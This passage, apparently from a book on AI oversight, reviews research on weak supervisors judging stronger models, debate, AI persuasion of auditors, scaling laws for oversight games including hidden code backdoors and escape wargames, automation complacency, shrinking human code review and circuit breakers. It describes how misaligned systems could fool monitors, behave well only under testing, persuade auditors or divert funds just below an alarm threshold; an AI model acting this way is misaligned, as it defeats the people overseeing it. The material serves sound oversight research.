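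## Experiments with weak supervisors and stronger models

Whether a legislature could rely on one AI system to check another depends on how well a weaker party can judge a stronger one. Nobody can test this yet with a system that outperforms every expert, so researchers create a capability gap. They choose a task whose answers they know and have a strong model do it. Then they ask a smaller model, or a person who lacks some of the facts, to judge the result, and count how often the judgement is right. This field, called scalable oversight, is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge or train a stronger system.

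The equivalent at the bank would be an auditor who already knows which of the engineer's changes are faulty and counts how many of those the manager approves. The auditor can measure the manager's skill exactly, but only on changes that somebody already understands.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate their answers and then training the models to produce answers that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when they often can't. The team, at OpenAI, replaced the human rater with a small model and the superhuman system with a much larger one:

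1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes.
2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

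If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 75%, then training on the weak labels recovers 15 of the 30 points between the small model and the large model's best score, or half. A large model that copied the small model exactly, including its mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

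The large models almost always outperformed their weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has learned a lot about most tasks from its earlier training on text, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task people want done.

The size of the effect varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of the older GPT-2. An extra training term that rewarded the large model for favouring its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the recovered share was close to zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. The method did worst on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. The large models usually recovered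 about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the most closely related to control, because developers use reward models to train assistants.

When the gap was large, the student's accuracy also often rose at first and then fell as further training taught it the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, so even a more capable student still needs a reasonably good teacher.

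Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, a future system will probably know human habits very well, so it could easily learn to reproduce a human rater's judgments, errors included. Their large models had no comparable knowledge of how small models go wrong. Second, the large models had read text in which people performed these tasks well. No such text exists for skills that people lack, so weak labels might not be enough to bring those skills out.

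### Debate between two advisers

Other methods are meant to improve the supervisor's judgement directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each system therefore has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

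Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases and the right one in the rest.

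| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With a single adviser, the judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because its arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones. In debate, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the correct answer gained more. The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

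Debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this safeguard, a debater could make up a different story to support the wrong answer. The judges' only disadvantage was a lack of information. They could have answered most of the questions themselves after reading about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the gap between judges and debaters was much narrower than the one between people and a system whose reasoning they can't follow.

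Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate across a wider range of gaps between judges and debaters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. Debate again worked better than a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. But when the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed only in being less capable, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one. When there was a text to read, judges did best by reading it themselves. Most of the benefit that Khan and colleagues measured therefore probably came from debaters passing on facts, rather than from judges recognising better reasoning.

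Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. The adviser chose correctly on 84% to 88% of the questions without images, but the judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones, and their average accuracy improved little.

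These experiments measured how well existing models debated when instructed to, and none trained the debaters through debate. The original proposal was to reward systems for winning debates over a long period of training, which might make them better at exposing lies or at telling them. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate judgements, which is mildly encouraging. They also suspect that debate would work better if researchers trained the judges for it.

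### People as judges

Early results with human supervisors were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone, which suggested that they could recognise good answers they couldn't have produced themselves.

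Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer on the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models learn more.

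In their own first study, Recchia and colleagues told 192 participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. A method of supervision needs to beat that score to be worth the effort. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but produced no overall advantage. Such a result is likely when a model is usually right, because small losses on the questions it gets right can cancel larger gains on those it gets wrong. At 75% accuracy, a loss of 4 percentage points on the former cancels a gain of 12 points on the latter.

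In the second study, people checked the model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Because these participants did check, this differs from automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that is usually right.

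People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In a series of experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with an AI assistant about science, logic and probability questions that most people find hard. One version always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they went along with the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time.

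Those participants had only four earlier conversations to learn from, and the questions were chosen to be confusing, so an experienced supervisor might do better in her own field. But the result fits the evidence on human experts, who are easier to supervise when bad results show up quickly.

Jones and colleagues also tested for a truth advantage, meaning that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. They found one only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Only one side argued in these conversations, so the finding does not contradict the results on debate. But it suggests that a supervisor is no harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones unless she hears an opposing argument or already knows something about the subject.

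### Advisers who try to agree

In debate, models have to keep defending their assigned answer even if they find that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets models change their answers. Two strong models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the specific step or premise on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

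The researchers used graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right. The judges averaged 19.6% accuracy without help. They reached 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent opinions, and 62.1% after the advisers had tried to resolve their disagreement.

These averages favor the new method over debate, but it looks weaker in other comparisons. Only one of the two advisers was right on each question, so a judge who chose between them by tossing a coin would have scored 50%, about the same as after a debate. The better adviser of each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always followed that adviser would have slightly outscored the new method, although she would have needed to know which adviser was better.

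The judge also had almost no influence on the result. The advisers nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judge models accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of that judge's errors therefore came from accepting a false answer the advisers had agreed on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judge kept formal authority while the advisers had real authority.

Jiang and colleagues recognise this risk and call such cases agreement traps. They also assume that the advisers honestly try to find the answer. Two copies of a system with the same hidden aim might agree immediately, so the method would give people no warning. The method looks more useful for correcting honest mistakes, especially when the judge is weak. In one pairing of advisers, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

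### When the supervisor can be argued with

A supervisor who talks to a system gives it a chance to influence her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large that influence can be in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again.

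The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study their earlier conversations, practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

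The AI led because it could deliver more information. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took roughly 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but their experiments don't test this directly. The participants considered policy questions, most of which have no agreed answer, whereas an auditor can check a system's claims by running the code or asking for records. The participants also had no duty to resist persuasion and no training in resisting it. Still, an auditor who relies mainly on a system's explanations is in a similar position, and may not notice that they have shaped her judgement.

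The results with the slower AI suggest that, as a precaution, supervisors could limit how much a system may write and how fast, much as Khan and colleagues limited each debate transcript to 900 words. This would remove part of the system's advantage but not its persuasiveness, since the slower AI still did as well as coached champions. Short explanations may also leave out what a supervisor needs to understand a complicated decision. Supervisors can avoid that trade-off when they are able to check outcomes independently, without discussing them with the system.

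### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The experiments so far each measure a single gap in capability between supervisor and model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful supervision changes as that gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a supervisor, the Guard, and a stronger opponent, Houdini, that tries to get past it.

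They describe skill with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the supervisor's rating in the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

Each model has a general rating for its overall ability, taken from a public website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expect the two kinds of rating to follow a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between *g*₁ and a higher level, *g*₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

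rating = lowest rating + α × (general ability − *g*₁)

The slope α measures how much each extra point of general ability improves a model's performance in the game. Above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as possible, so further ability adds nothing. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence can't beat a careful adult. In the experiments, models stopped improving at a simple counting game once they had discovered the perfect strategy.

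The upper plateau shows how a weaker supervisor could remain effective against a much more capable system. People could try to design checks in which extra capability soon stops helping the supervised system. The physical keys that Luuk recommends may be one such check, if the system cannot obtain a key or deceive the person who holds it.

Engels and colleagues then had models of different strengths play four games that stand in for real oversight problems. The last column gives their estimate of how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points above the first trusted supervisor in general ability. The estimate allows for a chain of several supervisors and assumes the best number of steps.

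| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a hidden opponent among them | Both sides improved, the five players faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects it | Both sides improved, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
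| Wargames | One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another tries to stop it | Monitors improved, escaping models hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate's win rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The rate is far higher than in the other three games, but a random player almost never wins those. The figures are therefore more useful for studying each game than for ranking the four.

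In the hidden-code experiments, more capable attackers did better mainly because more of their programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers, so the supervisors may have been less outmatched at detection than the 10% figure suggests. The weakness of the wargame is that a third model decided what happened and whether the AI had escaped, and describing a clever escape to a model is much easier than carrying one out.

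Even with these reservations, the estimates fall far short of the standards that governments set for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a nuclear reactor to have fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation. In the best of their four estimates, oversight fails nearly half the time, and all four decline further or stay near chance as the supervised system becomes stronger.

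### Why more supervisors do not always help

Nested oversight tries to bridge a wide capability gap in small steps. A trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. Burns and colleagues tried a similar approach in training, with two intermediate models between teacher and student. It helped considerably with chess, where large gaps had been the problem, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

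Elo arithmetic shows why the benefit is limited. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the game favours supervisors, so a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If there are *n* equal steps, the opponent is 400/*n* points more capable at each step, and the chance that every step succeeds is

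[1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − 400)/400))]ⁿ

| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Adding a second step helps because it makes each contest much easier for the supervisor. Further steps make each contest only slightly safer while adding more chances to fail. A supervisor with a 400-point advantage loses one time in eleven even against an opponent of equal ability. Smaller steps can't reduce the risk at each step below that level, so a very long chain almost certainly fails somewhere.

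The best number of oversight steps depends on the game. If supervisors had no built-in advantage, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step becomes best as a game grows very hard for the supervisor. Nested oversight works best where supervisors already have an advantage, so finding or designing such tasks matters more than adding steps.

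The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that the first supervisor misses might spread through the whole chain, or the systems might learn from each other's mistakes. It also assumes that a system is fully trustworthy once its supervisor has succeeded. If people can't tell whether a step has succeeded, they may appoint a compromised system as the next supervisor and then rely on its report that all is well. Human hierarchies have the same weakness when a dishonest manager appoints the people below him, but outsiders such as auditors and journalists can sometimes interrupt the chain.

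Developers would also need to repeat the process with each new generation of systems. If every repetition carries the same risk *p* of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *k* repetitions is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This chance falls below half after seven repetitions if the risk is 10%, and after almost 700 if it is 0.1%. Engels and colleagues conclude that the number of repetitions matters as well as the risk of each one, and that policy could reduce that number.

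### Known answers and cooperative models

To count a supervisor's mistakes, researchers need to know the correct answers, so most of these experiments use exam questions, puzzles and short stories. Methods that work on such tasks may also work on problems that nobody can solve yet, but the experiments can't confirm this. The gaps between supervisors and models are also fairly narrow. Khan's judges would have understood the story if someone had given it to them, so they faced what Rost calls opacity. None of the experiments asked a human to judge reasoning that no human could follow.

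The models may also have been easier to supervise than a system with aims of its own. Khan's and Kenton's teams both took models trained to be honest and told them to defend false answers. Such models may be poor liars, which would make debate look more effective than it is. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive, which they consider less realistic than training them to do so over time. A misaligned system might also cooperate during tests because it expected to gain more by waiting, and its reason for cooperating would be hidden information of the kind Rauba and colleagues describe.

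Some biases in these studies make supervision look less effective than it could be. The judges in most of the studies had little practice. Real supervisors could also combine several methods, look at past performance and inspect a system's written reasoning for as long as it stays readable, so weak results from a single conversation do not rule out much more effective supervision.

AI systems may help find one. In August 2026 Anthropic described its work on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that research how to align AI. Some of this research is easy to check. If such a system proposed a better way to train a strong model on weak labels, people could score the method against withheld answers without understanding why it worked, provided the system could not see the answers or tamper with the scoring. Research on whether a system is secretly misaligned has no answer key. People would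 have to judge the argument themselves or ask another AI system to judge it, and would again be weak supervisors of a stronger researcher.

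## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Psychologists and engineers have studied how well pilots and plant operators supervise machines that usually do the work better than they can. People held these jobs long before anyone had to check an AI system's research. Unlike the volunteers in most oversight experiments, they supervise for years, see few errors and have other work to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

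*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens to operators once a computer takes over routine control of a plant or aircraft. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

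Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

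Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

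Some of her remedies keep the operator in practice, through a short period of manual control in every shift or training on a simulator. Others change the machine so that its failures are obvious, because automatic control can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until it is beyond control. If people must check the machine's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The plant should shut itself down if stopping is cheap and simple, but only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

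Bainbridge's paper is a short review of other people's studies, and it covers machines that followed rules written by people. An operator could at least look up what such a machine was supposed to do, which is seldom possible with a system trained on data. The loss of skill probably applies directly to AI. The bank manager in the earlier example relied on a second engineer for help. If an AI system writes all the bank's code for ten years, that engineer may no longer be skilled enough to provide it. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants in her day, where the first supervisors were former manual operators and the next generation could not be expected to have their skills.

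### Automation complacency

Automation complacency occurs when supervisors stop checking a machine that is usually right. It is closely related to automation bias, which means trusting the machine so much that one ignores other evidence, including one's own senses. Researchers have found complacency among both experts and novices in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, and training does little to remove it. It gets worse when the supervisor has other tasks. It largely disappears when the machine is plainly unreliable, because people then keep watching, so the danger is greatest with a machine that works nearly all the time.

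This has led a growing number of specialists to accept, somewhat reluctantly, a strict rule that organisations should generally use a decision tool in high-stakes work only if it is significantly better than people at that decision. They reason that supervisors will defer to a tool that usually works, whatever their instructions, so the results will depend mainly on the tool's error rate. Deference does damage if the tool is worse than a good professional, but little harm if it is much better, because the supervisor would seldom have improved on its decisions.

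An organisation can soften the rule in two ways. It can divide a decision into parts, automate only those that a machine does extremely well, and leave people real work on the rest. It can also use an obviously imperfect tool as an extra source of information. For example, a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend may draw on far more records than a judge could read, and its visible flaws may keep the judge alert. That protection weakens as the program improves, because the judge has fewer reasons to doubt it.

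The rule makes sense for tools whose errors are unintentional and whose performance people can measure. It is harder to apply to a system that might behave well while being measured and differently afterwards. Average performance can also hide rare kinds of cases that the tool handles badly. As a tool improves, human checks add less and supervisors do them less attentively. When a system is far more capable than its supervisors, following the rule means accepting that they no longer correct it.

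### What a human check adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The comparisons use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

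In one set of experiments in the review with a single design, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy when the AI was better at the task and raised it when people were better. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence, made no significant difference on average.

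The review predates current models and covers accuracy on tasks that the person and the system could each attempt alone. It therefore can't show whether a person would catch a system that was trying to cause harm. More recent experiments suggest that the basic difficulty remains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) focused on questions where the model had low confidence and human judgement should matter most. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. The experiment did not find the same over-reliance when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer.

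People also override good advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been correct in about two thirds of those. Overriding correct advice lowered their accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, and overriding wrong advice raised it by at most 9.7, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice. The experiment tested four forms of advice. Participants accepted more of the correct advice with the fourth form than with the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught fewer of the errors (35.4% against 43.8%). The richer forms of advice changed how often people agreed with the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

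A short calculation shows why a better tool makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, and everything she overturns changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Her check then changes the overall accuracy by

*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

This is positive only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). In the fourth version of the experiment, *d* was 0.354 and *f* was 0.226, so reviewers like these would improve a tool's output only if the tool was wrong more than 39% of the time. A reviewer who has learned to trust a good tool overturns fewer correct answers, but she also becomes complacent and catches fewer wrong ones. If *f* falls to 0.01 and *d* to 0.1, her review still helps only if the tool is wrong more than 9% of the time. With a tool that errs once in a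 hundred cases, she would introduce about ten errors for each one she removed.

However, counting every error equally undervalues the reviewer's check. If she can delay a payment for an hour instead of overriding the tool's decision, a false alarm does very little harm, while a missed fraud may do a great deal. In the last example, her check would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The case for human review is therefore strongest when actions are rare and irreversible, and when the reviewer can pause them without knowing the right answer.

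Effective supervision depends on the supervisor's willingness to admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated that willingness, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and say "I don't know" somewhat more, but still far less often than people who had no AI. The payments were small, and a professional who could lose her licence might be more careful.

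### When output outgrows review

Participants in experiments usually get one case at a time, but at work cases pile up. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

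The 564 developers who were active for at least three months went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to each developer's own use of AI, because output was rising across the whole company. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

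Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the extra work went:

| Human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Equivalent number in April 2026 |
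|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, so people did not obviously become lazier. But the number of changes that no human had reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number approved without comment almost tripled.

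The company's quality figures changed little. Its merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. Even an unchanged merge rate would be weak evidence about quality, because reviewers decide what to merge and the way they reviewed had changed. If they checked the work less closely, the rate could stay the same while quality fell.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is better evidence because it depends on what happens after merging, and it fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault. A security hole that nobody has exploited, or code that will be hard to maintain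 in three years, leaves both figures unchanged. Rising volume also dilutes the revert rate, and developers may have used AI for safer changes.

At least three explanations fit these figures. The AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, people may never have caught much, or faults may be building up undetected. The company met its target in all three cases, but it still controls the quality of its code only in the first two, and it can't tell from its own figures which case it is in.

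Studies of public software projects differ on how often code is merged without review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents had written in popular projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI had received no outside review or comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project and found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether people or agents wrote it. These findings can all be true if a minority of very busy projects accounts for most of the unreviewed changes. In projects that skip reviews, people seem to consider the risk, since they leave 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

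The number of comments on a code change is an unreliable sign of human attention, because AI agents can write many of them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, and inferred that reviewers were more engaged. But in the popular projects with many unreviewed changes, agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations including many AI developers, counted only comments by humans. It found that these fell relative to the amount of code, for both human-written and AI-written changes. AI-written changes were also typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. This gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may partly reflect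 who uses AI and how much they produce.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Management theorists call the number of workers that one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many one expert can supervise without getting too tired or letting too many mistakes through. They give no number, and expect the answer to depend on the task, how serious mistakes would be, and how capable and reliable both the agents and the overseer are. Close supervision is expensive, and may be justified for critical work but not for routine work.

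If a supervisor has to check everything, the time each review takes limits how many agents she can oversee. If an agent finishes a change every 30 minutes and a careful review takes 10, she can keep up with three agents, provided she never takes a break. If the agents become twice as fast and her reviews still take 10 minutes, she can no longer keep up with two. The number of agents she can supervise falls as they improve, whereas human staff usually need less supervision as they become more skilled.

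Human managers get round this limit by checking only some of the work, which works well for finding frequent faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose one change in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the supervisor examines a random 5% of all changes. Even if she recognises every harmful change she examines, she will on average find the first one after 20,000 changes, by which time about 19 others will have gone through. She could instead ask another AI system to pick out suspicious changes, but then she depends on its choices, much as Bainbridge's operator depends on his alarm.

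Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from questioning a captain. They worry that an AI agent may similarly fail to challenge a bad instruction. A human supervisor might also stop raising objections to an AI system if nearly all her earlier ones turned out to be wrong, even though she has the formal authority to stop the system.

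### Circuit breakers in the stock market

Financial exchanges have controls that work without anyone understanding individual trading decisions. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. According to the official investigation, one trader had started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price or time. As other programs passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the trader's program sold faster. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, which was too short for any human to diagnose the problem. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

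The stock market already had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 never reached their lowest threshold of 10%. Regulators have since tightened them. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the trading day. At 20%, trading ends for the day. A separate rule for individual shares sets a price band around the average of the previous five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

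The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. It gave people time to think but did not stop prices from falling, nor was it meant to. On 16 March it halted trading almost as soon as the market opened, and the index still finished the day about 12% down. It is uncertain whether prices would have fallen further without it. Badly chosen thresholds can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that stopped trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and the authorities suspended it.

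A circuit breaker reacts only to the quantity it measures. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The market as a whole hardly moved, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

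The bank could install a similar control by stopping all transfers whenever the outflow in one hour exceeds a fixed sum. This would limit the damage from almost any sudden failure, including those nobody had imagined, so in Ashby's terms a single response would deal with a great variety of disturbances. It works because a pause does little harm, the outflow is easy to measure, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the system it restrains. It helps little where a pause is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight, or where the first harmful act is irreversible. It also doesn't stop slow harm. A system with access to the limit could divert slightly less than that sum every hour, and only someone who checked where the money went would notice.

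### Oversight as a legal duty

Lawmakers have relied more on human reviewers than on automatic limits. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

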